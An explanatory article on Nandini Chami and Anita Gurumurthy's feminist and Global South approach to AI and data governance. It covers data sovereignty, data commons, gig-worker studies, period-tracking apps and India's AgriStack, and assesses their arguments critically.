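# Nandini Chami on Feminist and Global South Perspectives on AI Governance

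## Nandini Chami, IT for Change and the ideas behind the work

Nandini Chami is a digital policy researcher and the deputy director of IT for Change, a non-profit organisation in Bengaluru, India. She studies the politics and economics of digital technology, especially its effects on women and on poorer countries. Since the late 2010s, her work has included the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the laws, standards and institutions that governments and others use to control how people build and use AI systems. Most proposals in the field deal with biased decisions and privacy. Chami and her usual co-author, Anita Gurumurthy, agree that both matter but argue that these proposals overlook who owns the data behind AI and who gains from it. Their approach is feminist in that they start from how the digital economy affects women with little money or power. They also write from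 the standpoint of the Global South, the countries with the least say in making international rules.

Chami is Deputy Director and Fellow for Research and Policy Engagement, according to the organisation's staff page, *ITfC Leadership Team*. She studied at the Tata Institute of Social Sciences in Mumbai, where she took a master's in community development, both urban and rural. An older author profile at Internet Policy Review lists her as a senior research associate leading work on community informatics, which is local communities' use of digital tools for their own purposes.

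Some of that work continues at Prakriye, IT for Change's field centre in Mysuru district, which has operated in villages there since 2005. Chami supports its training in digital tools for women's rights groups and its teaching programme for rural adolescent girls. In UN Women's *In the words of Nandini Chami* (2018), she described information centres that the organisation was building with women's collectives in 55 to 60 villages. A young local woman runs each centre day to day, and the centres share information about welfare schemes and entitlements. Girls aged 13 to 17 made photo essays, audio stories and videos that questioned the expectations placed on them, and some later persuaded their parents to let them go to college in the nearest town instead of marrying at 18. Chami did not say how many, and she was describing her own organisation's programme. She argued that access to technology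 is too low a goal, because a connection matters to a woman when she can use it to widen her choices in life.

IT for Change was founded in 2000. It has special consultative status with the United Nations Economic and Social Council, which lets it attend the council's meetings and submit statements but not vote. It is openly an advocate as well as a research body, and describes most mainstream thinking on technology and development as "techno-utopic", market-fundamentalist or both. Gurumurthy, a founding member and the executive director, leads its research and advocacy on data and AI governance. She also sits on the data governance working group of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, so she takes part in some of the processes that she and Chami criticise.

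### Whose argument is it?

Chami has published little alone. Her *Curriculum Vitae* (2018) lists eighteen key publications, some of them then forthcoming, and Gurumurthy is first author of fifteen. The other three are a 2013 article on social media and activism, a 2016 study of e-government in India and a 2018 paper for the UN Commission on the Status of Women on new ways to measure progress towards gender equality. Neither author order nor later interviews show who thought of what. When the journalist Saumya Kalia interviewed Chami and Gurumurthy by email around India's AI summit in February 2026, they answered throughout as "we" (Kalia, 2026, *We Need To Remove The Halo Around AI*).

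Chami has since written with more co-authors. IT for Change's list of her recent work includes a brief on farm data with Gurumurthy and Rudraksh Lakra, and a chapter on global governance with Gurumurthy and Amay Korjan. There are also submissions from IT for Change and from a coalition, the Global Digital Justice Forum. A position in a joint paper therefore belongs to all its authors, and one in a submission belongs to the body that issued it. The UN Women interview is one of the few places where Chami speaks for herself, though even there she often uses "we" to mean IT for Change.

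### From internet access to data

The pair came to AI through an older question about who gets to use the internet and on what terms. In 2015 that question became a national dispute in India. Facebook and the telecom company Reliance Communications had launched a service, later renamed Free Basics, that let people open selected websites without paying for data. Opponents said that it broke net neutrality, the principle that networks treat all traffic alike, and that it would leave the poor with a lesser internet. The telecom regulator's consultation drew more than 2.4 million submissions. On 8 February 2016 the regulator banned differential pricing of data services, except for public emergency services and closed networks.

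Campaigners celebrated the ruling, but Gurumurthy and Chami (2016), in *Internet governance as 'ideology in practice'*, were more doubtful. They argue that the regulator reached the right result by market reasoning, objecting to Free Basics because it kept consumers from making an informed choice. On that reasoning, the ruling protects people who can already pay for a connection and leaves open whether those who cannot pay have a right to one.

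They read 23 "counter-comments", in which each side answered the other, because the 2.4 million submissions were too many to study. Sixteen opposed differential pricing and seven supported it. Eleven of the opponents wanted universal access, with public provision for people unable to pay, but Save the Internet, the campaign that led the opposition, did not. This small sample of organised groups can show which arguments the regulator received, but not what the public thought. The regulator's next step is consistent with their reading. In May 2016 it opened a consultation on letting internet platforms offer free data, provided that telecom companies did not act as gatekeepers.

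*The Free Basics (of Facebook) debate in India* concludes that Free Basics was neither discriminatory nor contrary to net neutrality, comparing it with goods and services that the Indian government gives free to selected groups of poor people. The comparison has some merit, since a partial service may be better than none. But Facebook, unlike a government, did not answer to voters for what it chose to give away.

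Gurumurthy and Chami (2016) argue in *Data: The new four letter word for feminism* that platforms turn acts of friendship and care into behavioural data from which private firms profit. They see privacy law as only part of the answer and call for a data commons, in which data is a shared social resource that no holder owns outright. They also call for "data sovereignty for communities", which small self-governing groups of citizens would exercise.

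One of their examples is the agricultural company Monsanto's purchase of the data firm Climate Corp in 2013. They expected control of farm data to let Monsanto steer what farmers buy. Their diagnosis is stronger than their proposals. They point to experiments in city politics, such as Spanish municipalism, as signs that local self-government is possible, but concede that these do not address men's power over women. They also do not settle who counts as a member of a community, or what happens when members disagree about their data.

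In a third step, Gurumurthy, Chami and Alemany Billorou (2018) extended the argument to the world economy in *Gender Equality in the Digital Economy*, written for a joint project of IT for Change and DAWN, a network of feminist scholars and activists from the South. They call intelligence drawn from data "the new factor of production", as land and labour were in earlier economies. They argue that countries that cannot process their own data will stay in the low-paid parts of the economy, and that poor women there will lose most. They propose, among other remedies, a collective right to data, which would let communities decide what others may collect about them and how it serves their own development.

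Much of the case rests on prediction. Gurumurthy and colleagues cite a World Economic Forum estimate that women held over 57% of the jobs that automation would displace by 2026, and they admit that many such projections draw on developed countries and a few large emerging economies. They add that job counts would miss the worst of the harm. For example, a women's group that cooks for city customers loses income when orders move online, but this isn't counted as a lost job. That is a fair point about informal work, but it also makes the prediction hard to test.

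Their account of trade politics is more concrete. In December 2017, 119 of the 164 members of the World Trade Organization backed a non-binding declaration on women and trade. Women's rights activists rejected it as "pink-washing" because they saw it as a way to revive the push for binding e-commerce rules, which richer countries had just failed to win. Most of the later argument was in place by 2018, and in 2019 Gurumurthy and Chami applied it to AI governance as a whole.

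### The terms the argument uses

"Global South" means the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific that are poorer or have less say in making global rules. The grouping is political, so it includes India, which lies entirely north of the equator, and excludes Australia, which lies south of it. The term also doesn't imply that a Southern government speaks for its people. In the interview with Kalia, Gurumurthy and Chami say that India's recent position on digital trade comes close to what the large technology companies want, and they hope for visions of the South that challenge those of states.

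Gurumurthy and Chami's main criticism of mainstream AI governance, made in *The Wicked Problem of AI Governance* (2019), is that even the better proposals correct misrecognition and leave maldistribution alone. The terms are best known from the political philosopher Nancy Fraser, whom they cite in the Free Basics article. Misrecognition is the injustice of being demeaned or excluded because of who one is, and maldistribution is the denial of a fair share of resources. If a bank's software rejects a shopkeeper's loan application because she is a woman, that is misrecognition, and an audit for bias might catch it. Now suppose she sells through an online marketplace that treats every seller alike, keeps all the sales records and uses them to launch rival products. This is maldistribution, because the marketplace takes most of the gain from information that she and the other sellers produced,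 but an audit for bias would find nothing wrong. The two injustices overlap, since the woman denied a loan is also poorer for it.

They want more than money to be distributed fairly. "Equality of autonomy", a phrase they draw from the economist Amartya Sen, means a fair spread across society of the ability and means to choose one's course in life. Two girls in a Mysuru village may own the same kind of phone. If one can use it to find a college and has parents who will let her go, while the other must marry at 18, the girls have equal access to technology but very unequal autonomy. No rule about devices or software could meet this standard without changes in schooling, income and family life.

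The right to development applies a similar idea to whole peoples. The UN General Assembly declared in 1986 that peoples have a right to take part in development and benefit from it, and that states have a duty to make policy for it. The declaration does not bind states as a treaty does. A government that wants to plan buses for remote districts, for example, needs to know where people travel, and a foreign ride-hailing company may hold the best records. *Radicalising the AI governance agenda* (2019), a version of the *Wicked Problem* paper for the yearbook GISWatch, relies on this kind of case to argue that a state cannot carry out its duty to plan if it has no authority over the data that planning requires.

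That authority goes by the name of data sovereignty, and the phrase misleads unless the writer says whose sovereignty is meant. Medical records show the difference:

| Who decides | What the decision might be |
|---|---|
| A person | A patient refuses to let a clinic share her file |
| A community | A village sets conditions before a drug company may study its pooled records |
| A state | A government requires hospitals to keep records on servers inside the country |

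Gurumurthy and Chami use the word mostly for communities and states; for individuals, they tend to speak of privacy and control over personal data. The claims of states, communities and individuals can conflict. A government that keeps all records within the country gains power over foreign companies, but the village may gain none, and the patient may have more to fear from her own state. They know this danger, since Gurumurthy and colleagues warn of an alliance between states and companies in surveillance, but their case for national control over data still needs to answer it.

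The remaining terms describe who makes the rules. Multilateral rule-making among states works like a meeting where all the owners in an apartment block vote on a rule about noise. In plurilateral rule-making, a few owners agree on a rule among themselves and later press the others to adopt it. GISWatch gives the AI recommendation of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, as an example. In a multistakeholder meeting, the owners sit down with tenants, the caretaker and the company that services the lift. The Internet Governance Forum works this way. APC (2019), a network of groups that campaign on internet rights, counted several thousand people at the forum's Berlin session in November 2019.

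Each method has a drawback. A vote of all the owners is slow, and a pact among a few leaves out people it will later affect. In the mixed meeting, the lift company may be the only party that can afford to send someone every week. The methods can also be combined. In September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a framework for multistakeholder cooperation, by multilateral agreement.

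## The 2019 papers on AI governance and economic power

The India office of the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, commissioned *The Wicked Problem of AI Governance* for a series on AI in India. The office wanted to know whether investors, technology companies, users or society as a whole would benefit from AI. Gurumurthy and Chami delivered the paper in October 2019. It is mostly about the world economy and has little on India. Their shorter GISWatch version keeps the main argument but omits the section on weapons, the table of debates, the farm example and the economic forecasts. It goes further than the long paper in naming data localisation (rules that make companies store data inside a country) as a measure that governments need, where the long paper refers more loosely to sovereign control.

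The long paper examines each of four debates about AI for a question about economic power that most participants had not asked.

| Debate | What most proposals dealt with in 2019 | What the authors found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Biased data and algorithms; privacy | A few companies' hold on data and the power it gives them |
| Work | Welfare and retraining for people who lose their jobs | A right of countries and communities to build their own advantage in AI |
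| Public sphere | Making platforms account for their algorithms | Binding international duties, and firm limits on profiling people |
| Weapons | A ban on lethal autonomous weapons; norms for facial recognition | Foreign control of the AI infrastructure that poorer countries rely on |

### Intelligence capital and the small farmer

The idea of "intelligence capital" connects the four debates. Gurumurthy and Chami use the term for the economic power that comes from processing large stores of data. A company that runs a popular service collects data from it and uses that data to make the service more efficient, which attracts more customers and produces more data. A rival without the data has trouble starting. Gurumurthy and Chami argue that large companies keep their data to themselves partly to stop competing AI products from appearing.

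Their farm example shows why privacy law cannot deal with the problem. Privacy law protects data traceable to a person, and soil and climate readings usually identify nobody. A company with sensors and drones across thousands of small farms might see that a district is about to need a certain pesticide, and raise the price before the farmers know they need it. The farmers would all pay more, even though none of them had lost privacy or suffered discrimination.

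The pricing scenario is only one way this could happen. The paper says briefly that such data lets big agricultural companies "game" the markets for seeds, fertiliser and other inputs at small farmers' expense, and its only source is an earlier paper by the same two authors. The example therefore shows a real gap in the law, but not that any company has used it.

### Work, the public sphere and weapons

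The chapter on work relies heavily on forecasts from the time. Consultancies expected AI to add $13 trillion to $15 trillion to the world economy by 2030, and Gurumurthy and Chami cite a projection that developing countries would get 11% of the gain. They also cite estimates that AI would put over 40% of the world's workers out of work within 15 to 25 years, and over two thirds of workers in developing countries. The 40% figure came from a magazine report of one expert's prediction. The period it covers runs from 2034 to 2044, so it is too early to tell whether the prediction was right.

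Later estimates have tended to count the jobs that AI could affect, including those it might make more productive. In January 2024 the International Monetary Fund put these at almost 40% of jobs worldwide but only 26% in low-income countries, the reverse of the pattern in the 2019 figures. It also warned that poorer countries were less ready to benefit from AI. The IMF's politics are very different from the pair's, but its warning is close to their main point, which doesn't depend on how many jobs disappear.

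Gurumurthy and Chami argue that rich countries can tax their AI companies to support people who lose work, while poorer countries have few such companies to tax. Experts told Southern governments to train workers and encourage start-ups. Gurumurthy and Chami reply that a country develops by competing with others to move into better-paid parts of the world economy, and that skills are of limited use without access to data. They accuse the United States and its allies of using trade talks to keep data moving freely to American platforms. They say these governments also resisted demands that foreign companies disclose their source code, although existing trade rules on investment let a country make disclosure a condition of entry.

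A state's ability to regulate social media also depends on its bargaining power. Members of the European Parliament could call for an audit of Facebook's profiling in 2018 because Facebook needs the European market. A small country that made the same demand might lose a service its citizens use to talk to each other. The pair therefore want international duties on companies rather than relying on each state to write its own.

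Gurumurthy and Chami argue that a ban on autonomous weapons would not address a less visible kind of domination. Chinese companies were selling surveillance and smart-city systems to countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and the CIA's venture fund was backing image recognition start-ups. They expect governments that depend on Chinese systems to come under pressure to follow China's agenda. Their discussion reads more as a warning than a finding, since they cite no government that has done so for this reason.

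### The two remedies

The first remedy is a binding global agreement that recognises states' data sovereignty as part of the right to development, because that right comes with a duty to plan.

The duty to plan justifies access to information, but not sovereignty over it. Governments already require companies to file accounts and answer statistical surveys without claiming the underlying records. The claim to sovereignty also depends on the theory of intelligence capital, in which whoever controls the data decides who can build an AI industry.

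Public data pools are the main instrument. Governments would publish machine-readable data on things like forests and power grids, with stricter rules for personal data. Companies above a set market share could be required to open their data to competitors, especially start-ups. Gurumurthy and Chami warn against selling access to the pools, because foreign corporations would outbid small local firms. They also don't want the national executive to control everything, and suggest that city governments and women's development agencies run their own systems. A community that objected to its government's use of a pool would still have little recourse beyond audits by the data protection authority.

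The second remedy is binding rules on transnational companies. National governments would audit algorithms, limit profiling, stop foreign investors from taking over local start-ups and make patent holders license basic AI techniques on fair terms. A UN treaty on business and human rights would cover companies that a single state cannot reach. In GISWatch, the pair call the whole programme "data and AI constitutionalism", meaning that basic public rules, rather than contracts and company policy, should settle rights over data. In 2019 the programme was still mostly a general direction, since neither paper specifies which body would write or enforce the rules. A fuller proposal followed in 2021.

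### Where the instruments stand in 2026

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can still limit cross-border data transfers. A group of members had considered guaranteeing free data flows and banning data localisation, but dropped both provisions after the United States withdrew its support, according to Gurumurthy (2025) in *Submission to the UN CSTD Working Group on Data Governance*, for which Chami provided research support. In March 2026, 66 members decided to start applying the e-commerce agreement without those provisions, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026).

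At the same meeting, a ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions lapsed for the first time since 1998. In its *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), the Office of the US Trade Representative blames Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension to the end of 2030. The lapse affects tax more than control over data. Gurumurthy cites an estimate that the ban cost developing countries $56 billion in tariffs between 2017 and 2020. Countries outside the new agreement are now freer to charge these tariffs.

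Regional and bilateral deals increasingly conflict with the 2019 programme. *The Digital Trade Data Heist* (2026), from the South Centre, a body that represents developing countries, finds that agreements modelled on the US–Mexico–Canada pact restrict governments' power to limit data transfers or require local storage. Gurumurthy points out that such deals also stop governments from opening source code and algorithms to public scrutiny. At the G20 summit in 2019, Indonesia joined India and South Africa in refusing to endorse "data free flow with trust", a Japanese proposal, according to IT for Change's *Cross-border 'Data Flow With Data Rights'* (2022). But by July 2025 Indonesia had reportedly promised the United States "certainty" about data transfers, and received the same promise in return.

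Europe has gone furthest in making data sharing compulsory. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected machines a right to the data those machines produce. That could help a farmer with a smart tractor, though the right belongs to each user and not to a farming community. The business and human rights treaty has made the least progress. States began work on it after a UN resolution in 2014 and still had no agreed text in October 2025.

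### The economic case against localisation

Under data localisation rules, a company that works in several countries must pay for storage in each, and a small exporter may lose access to cheap foreign cloud services. *Economic implications of data regulation*, a 2025 OECD study with the WTO, estimates that if every country restricted its data flows, global GDP would fall by 4.5% and exports by 8.5%. If every country kept flows open but added safeguards, global GDP would rise by 1.77%, and GDP in low and lower-middle income countries would rise by over 4%. With no regulation at all, global GDP would fall by nearly 1%, because people would have less trust in digital trade.

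Oxford Economics' *How to regulate cross border data without creating barriers to growth* reports two further results from the same modelling. Economy-wide localisation combined with transfer bans has almost nine times the impact of targeted restrictions. Removing existing localisation rules would raise GDP and exports, with larger gains for low-income economies.

IT for Change answers that hardly any country lets all its data leave, so the question is which data to keep and on what conditions. This is a good answer to the 4.5% figure, because nobody in this dispute proposes that every country close its borders to data, and the 2019 paper recommends that governments free data in some sectors and hold it in others. But it doesn't address the gains from removing existing rules, which are already much looser than a complete ban.

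The other answer is about who benefits. Gurumurthy compares data to a raw commodity that poorer countries export cheaply and buy back as expensive digital services. On this view, freer data flows could raise a country's GDP for now and still keep it in the worst-paid part of the digital economy. That is possible, and a model that weighs trade costs against trust may well not capture it. But to make their case, supporters of this view would have to show that keeping data at home helps a local industry grow, and neither the 2019 papers nor the 2022 brief includes an estimate of the effect.

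Requiring local storage would not be enough, because a foreign company can keep its records on a server in Mumbai and still refuse to share them with any Indian start-up. The useful part of the programme is the duty to share, which the pair argue in GISWatch that governments can enforce only if they also control transfers abroad. That seems too strong, since a government can fine a company or shut it out of the market, though such threats may have little effect when they come from a small country.

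### Is data still the scarce input?

In 2019 Gurumurthy and Chami acknowledged that developing countries had few resources for AI, but called the lack of global rules on data flows "the primary deterrent" to their progress. That ranking is less convincing now, because training a large model takes enormous computing power, and a country with plenty of data but few advanced chips cannot do it. Their organisation, IT for Change, has moved toward this view. In a June 2024 policy brief, listed in its *Assessing the AI Moment from a Global South Perspective*, it described limited computing power as a constraint on AI development and asked the G20 for guidelines on how to govern it.

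Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, challenge the argument in a different way. Even without a national data store, a hospital in a poor country can start with a strong model that someone else paid to train, largely on public internet text. But the hospital needs computing power to serve many users and local records to adapt the model to local diseases, and it depends on foreign developers to keep releasing new versions.

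So data is no longer the main obstacle to having a capable general-purpose model. But data that comes from running a service or monitoring a place, as in the farm example, is still scarce. This includes data on gig work, since nobody can download Zomato's full record of its riders' deliveries in Bengaluru.

### What platform workers reported

Chami is the second author of two studies of platform workers in India. For the first, *The Unbearable Lightness Of Being A Gig Worker* (2025), Ganapathy, Chami and Agarwal interviewed 11 women and 8 men in Kochi, Kolkata, Mumbai and New Delhi between March and May 2023. Fourteen of them delivered food or drove for ride-hailing apps, and the rest did salon work or home repairs. Sixteen worked full time on the platforms, averaging eight hours a day, and ten were their household's main earner.

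The study uses social reproduction theory, which is about the cooking, childcare and other mostly unpaid work that keeps people able to do paid work. The researchers found that families supply much of the flexibility that platforms advertise. Padma left a better job in a hospital because she could not take days off when her children were sick. She now delivers food, and her mother helps with the children. Madhavan delivered food part time while his wife worked full time and still did all the cooking.

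Ganapathy and colleagues conclude from such accounts that platforms profit from unpaid work in the home. The interviews show that these workers could not keep their hours without it. But the researchers spoke to nobody outside platform work, so they can't tell whether platforms rely on families more than other informal employers do.

The second study, *There's no ghost in the machine!* (Sanjay, Chami and colleagues, 2025), is about the software that assigns, times and rates the work. It draws on interviews with 26 workers and five union organisers between November 2024 and February 2025. Half of the workers were at an Amazon warehouse in Manesar, near Delhi, earning at most 14,000 to 18,000 rupees a month. They described a target of 1,200 scanned products an hour, which did not account for the loading they also had to do. One compared the job to riding a bike when "the meter is on their end",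 so only managers could see the speed. *Digital Bosses* (Madhulika T, Sanjay and Vaidya, 2025) covered similar ground for the same two institutions, without Chami.

Urban Company, which sends workers to customers' homes, has an app setting that accepts every job on the worker's behalf. A union organiser said that workers who turn it on may earn more but struggle to take breaks, so women with families tend to leave it off and earn less. This resembles the injustice that the 2019 papers describe, since the app offers everyone the same terms and women still earn less. But the evidence for this is one organiser's remark, and all 13 workers interviewed outside the warehouse were men.

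Riders for the delivery company Zomato told the researchers that the app sends fewer orders to anyone close to earning a bonus. Nancy, a food delivery worker in the earlier study, said that after she completed 79 of the 80 orders she needed for a bonus, the app would lock her out until the bonus period ended. The same suspicion came up in two separate groups of workers, but riders cannot see how the app chooses between them, and the researchers interviewed no managers. They also found some participants through union organisers, who may know more workers with complaints.

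Larger surveys cited by Sanjay and colleagues suggest that the complaints are common. In a survey of 10,000 drivers and delivery workers in eight Indian cities, over 68% reported arbitrary, unexplained deductions. A different business model may not prevent such treatment. Namma Yatri, a ride-hailing app, charges drivers a flat fee and takes no commission, yet the one driver interviewed said it offered him fewer rides after he had cancelled some.

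Indian law does little to help workers find out what the software does. Rajasthan's act on gig workers does not mention algorithms. Karnataka's 2025 act and the proposals in Telangana and Jharkhand let an individual worker request some information, but provide no way to challenge an unfair decision and give unions no right to ask. Sanjay and colleagues want companies to enter their algorithms in a public register, stating what each one is meant to maximise, and to share data with unions. A union could then check whether riders who are one order short of a bonus really do get fewer orders.

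## Period-tracking apps, farm data and collective rights over data

Period-tracking apps predict a user's next cycle from the dates she enters, and many also collect details about her moods, sex life and contraception. *Data Subjects in the Femtech Matrix* (Chami, Bharati and colleagues, 2021) examines how these apps handle this information and what that means for users in the Global South.

The team chose four apps with many users in the Global South: Clue, from a German company; Flo and MyFLO, from American companies; and Period Tracker, from a company in the British Virgin Islands. They read the apps' privacy policies and terms of service. They interviewed nine feminist digital rights activists from different countries between December 2020 and February 2021. They also spoke to the developers of drip and Periodical, two open-source apps from Germany that keep all data on the user's phone.

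The policies relied on one broad consent to collect a loosely defined range of data. MyFLO told users who disliked its practices that their only option was to stop using it. Flo reserved the right to share data with partners after removing identifying details, and its announced partners included the drug companies Myovant Sciences and Bayer. Clue did better, naming the outside companies that received data and giving an email address for users who wanted to stay out of research. But the researchers it worked with were almost all in the United States and Europe, and it did not explain how it chose them.

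What an app sends may differ from what its privacy policy promises. The team also interviewed activists rather than a sample of ordinary users, so most of the evidence of harm comes from other people's investigations. In 2019, for example, the campaign group Privacy International analysed the data traffic of Maya, an Indian app that was not among the four. It found that Maya notified Facebook whenever someone opened the app, and began sending data before the user had agreed to the privacy policy.

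Chami and colleagues ask how Indian users could hold Facebook responsible for what it later did with that data. They describe a deal between the two companies, but the traffic analysis doesn't show that there was one. An app can send data to Facebook simply because its developer used Facebook's free software tools, though Maya's users had no chance to refuse in either case.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers companies established in the EU wherever their users live, so it covers a Clue user in India. The study mistakenly treats the law as protecting only people inside the EU, which would mean that women elsewhere gain little by choosing a European app. GDPR rights would still be hard to enforce from India. Jelen Paclarin of the Women's Legal and Human Rights Bureau, one of the activists interviewed, asked who would file a case in an American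 or European court for a poor woman.

Even well-enforced consent would not stop companies from inferring health information about people who never shared it. If an app's users with irregular cycles also tend to buy certain products, a company that knows this can guess from another woman's shopping alone that she has an irregular cycle, even if she has never installed the app. Chami and colleagues cite a group of economists who warned in 2020 that Google could do something similar with data from Fitbit, the maker of fitness trackers, using the records of people who shared their data to predict the health of people who had not.

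### Is data part of the body?

People whose sexual images were shared without their consent often describe the harm as a violation of their bodies, much like sexual assault, and rarely as a breach of data protection. The Internet Democracy Project's *Towards an embodied approach to data* starts from this experience. Anja Kovacs and her colleagues at the project, an Indian research group, argue that the line between physical and virtual bodies no longer makes sense, and that the law should stop treating data as a resource anyone can mine. Kovacs and Jain also derived six principles for consent to data use from feminist work on consent, especially sexual consent. The blanket consent in period apps would be hard to defend on this view, because agreeing to one act does not mean agreeing to whatever follows.

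Gurumurthy and Chami (2022) accept this as a starting point in *Beyond data bodies*. They agree that data still affects people after their names are removed, because companies use anonymous data to sort people and decide how to treat them. They then argue that control over one's own data is not enough because, as the Fitbit example illustrates, someone who opts out can still be profiled from other people's data. Viljoen reaches a similar conclusion in American legal scholarship. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, she argues that much of data's social value and harm comes from how it relates people to one another as members of a population.

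They next criticize the call for better representation. In *Data Feminism*, Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein want data science to include the knowledge that people have as "living, feeling bodies". Gurumurthy and Chami reply that this may win marginal groups equal entry to a system that still has the same owners. Their example is Singles' Day, the shopping festival of the Chinese company Alibaba. It challenges the romantic conventions of Valentine's Day but also makes single people easier to sell to. A period app that dropped its pink flowers and worked well for transgender users would serve them better, but its owner would then hold more detailed data about them.

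They conclude that data sovereignty should include a collective right to decide what data is for. This right would exist alongside the individual's right to privacy and the state's authority over data within its borders.

Gurumurthy and Chami warn against "possessive individualism", the idea that a person owns herself and owes society nothing. This part of their criticism doesn't apply to Kovacs, because she and Jain draw on feminist criticism of the idea of property in the person. The deeper disagreement is about whether data is a resource at all. The Internet Democracy Project argues that calling it one makes surveillance look harmless, while Gurumurthy and Chami keep the idea of a resource and want to change who controls it. Each view suits some kinds of data better than others. An intimate photograph is closely tied to a person's body, a soil reading is not, and a million pooled period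 records fall somewhere in between.

Gurumurthy and Chami's *Feminist Frames for a Brave New Digitality* (2020) had already tried to explain why a collective might have a claim to data. The essay draws on posthumanism, a school of thought that rejects sharp lines between people, nature and machines. Property law usually lets owners keep others away from what they own, but Gurumurthy and Chami suggest that claims to data could rest instead on belonging, as a part belongs to a whole. This helps explain why data about a group might concern all its members.

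### How a data commons would work

Gurumurthy and Chami set out the legal design in two companion pieces. *Governing the abstract object of data* (2021) outlines a "semi-commons", in which a company may use the data it collects but may not keep everyone else out. *Governing the Resource of Data*, a 2022 working paper, develops the idea.

They divide data into layers. For a soil sensor, the physical layer is the sensor and the servers, the syntactic layer is the file of readings, and the semantic layer is what the readings mean, such as a shortage of nitrogen across a district. The company that installed the sensor could use the file and profit from it, but could not claim exclusive rights over what the readings reveal.

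Access would depend on who wanted the data and why. In *Who should govern our data?*, an article for The Hindu summarising the working paper, Cherian explains that individuals could see their own personal and non-personal data. Public agencies would have "authority access" to privately held non-personal data if a specific law allowed it for a legitimate public purpose. Companies could also obtain non-personal data, on conditions that fitted the country's economic and social policy. *Beyond data bodies* proposes separate conditions for commercial, non-commercial and public use of aggregate, anonymised data, but does not specify them.

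They suggest several ways to run a commons for health data. Trustees could manage public hospitals' records, patients could form a cooperative with its own period app, or volunteers could pool data for research under rules they set themselves. Each would move decisions about the data away from companies. During the pandemic, Facebook ran a health survey with university partners in more than 67 countries, and researchers who wanted the detailed answers needed approval from both Facebook and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In a commons, a public body or a cooperative would have made that decision.

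The plan is hard to reconcile with the period-app study, which found that anonymous data can still expose groups of people to profiling. The commons would open anonymous data to more users, so it can protect people only if it also restricts what those users do with the data. The study also proposed outlawing business models that profile intimate information for market research, so the commons would have to prohibit at least some commercial uses.

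Chami and colleagues praise drip, Periodical and UNICEF's Oky for keeping records on the phone, but those records can contribute to a data commons only if users volunteer them. Gurumurthy and Chami recognise this conflict, describing it as a balance between "data minimalism" and "data maximalism", but do not say where the balance should lie.

The semi-commons also does not extend to the most valuable part of the data economy. Gurumurthy and Chami admit that derived data, and the intelligence companies draw from it, need further work. This is a serious gap if, as they argue, intelligence capital is the main source of power, because a company could share its soil readings and keep the prediction model it built from them.

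### Farm data in India

AgriStack, the Indian government's system for linking farm databases, is a practical test of the idea. By late May 2025 it had issued about 60 million farmer IDs across 17 states, according to *Digital Public Infrastructure for Agriculture*, a profile by the international crop research institute ICRISAT. Lenders can get verified details of farmers, land and crops directly from the system, which speeds up loans, but they can also use such details to decide which farmers to avoid.

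In *Designing an effective data-sharing framework for AgriStack*, Gurumurthy, Chami and Lakra (2025) propose treating farmers as "data originators", meaning people whose activity gives rise to data, so that a farmer's rights would cover soil readings from her land as well as personal details. Under the EU's narrower Data Act, a farmer who hires a contractor to harvest her field has no claim to the data from the contractor's machine, because she neither owns nor leases the machine.

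Government bodies hold most of the data likely to enter AgriStack at first, while companies hold records from the services and equipment they provide. The proposal would give each party different access.

| Who wants data | What they want | Proposed terms |
|---|---|---|
| A farmer | Records from her own land, including those a company holds | Access that no contract can remove, and a right to take the records to another provider |
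| A company serving that farmer | Her records | Her consent to each use, and a permit for data from AgriStack |
| A company or researcher | Pooled data from many farms | A permit lasting up to five years, with public consultation and audit |
| A government agency | Company data, including the company's inferences | A possible legal duty to share, for needs such as dealing with crop failure |

Suppose an insurer wants to predict crop losses in a district from land records, crop maps and weather data. It would first consult a public register to see who holds each dataset, and then apply to a new regulator, the Agriculture Data Access Board. The board would check whether the model could harm particular groups, for example by leading to very high premiums for the smallest farmers. Farmers' organisations might help assess the application. If the board approved it, it would issue a permit stating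 the purpose, duration and fees. The insurer would have to explain how it was preventing discriminatory profiling and return any improved dataset to the common pool.

These checks would fill a gap. Some land records that contain farmers' personal details are already public, and India's 2023 data protection act does not cover such data. An insurer or lender can therefore use these records to build profiles of farmers without asking anyone's permission.

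Gurumurthy and colleagues also go beyond the earlier semi-commons by asking the government to consider compulsory access to companies' inferences, even those that intellectual property rules now protect. They do not say who would pay for the work of producing these inferences, or how much companies would still invest in it if they had to share them.

Purtova and van Maanen (2024), in *Data as an economic good, data as a commons, and data governance*, argue that policies that treat data as an economic good lead only to more data production and distract from other problems of digital society. The AgriStack proposal is open to this criticism, because part of the case for its duty to return data is that the pool would grow. A farmer might gain more from a fair price or a working irrigation canal than from another dataset about her field. But AgriStack already collects data, so rules for using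 that data would be worth having even if the government collected no more.

### Who decides for the collective?

In *The seduction of data sovereignty in India*, Nayantara Ranganathan, also of the Internet Democracy Project, argues that the Indian government has used data sovereignty mainly to assert power over foreign companies and compete in AI, while tightening its control over citizens. She concludes that this threatens individuals' sovereignty. In *Data sovereignty, of whom?*, Kovacs and Ranganathan (2019) ask how much choice the government's proposals leave Indians over their data. They argue that such proposals will benefit the public only if policy recognises data as an extension of people's bodies.

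Tiwari, Bali and colleagues wrote an essay, also called *Beyond Data Bodies*, with Chami and Gurumurthy after the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. They describe how police in Nebraska used Facebook messages to investigate whether a woman had helped her 17-year-old daughter end a pregnancy. They also point out that location data without names can reveal which clinics attract many visitors from other states. A large pool of reproductive data would be very useful to a government hostile to abortion, yet the essay proposes one, with a general guarantee of privacy but no specific limit on police access.

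Chami and colleagues concede that Southern governments may use data laws against their own people, as critics charge. They add that this criticism distracts from the failures of privacy law in rich countries and from the weakness of Southern states against global companies. Both points are reasonable, but citizens still need protection from their own governments.

The AgriStack proposal offers a better answer because it would require a statute, an independent assessment of each use and compliance with the Supreme Court's 2017 privacy ruling, under which any intrusion on privacy must be lawful and proportionate. These safeguards work only if Parliament and the regulator are willing to restrain the government. The 2023 data protection act gives some reason to doubt that they are, because it lets the central government exempt state agencies on grounds such as security and public order.

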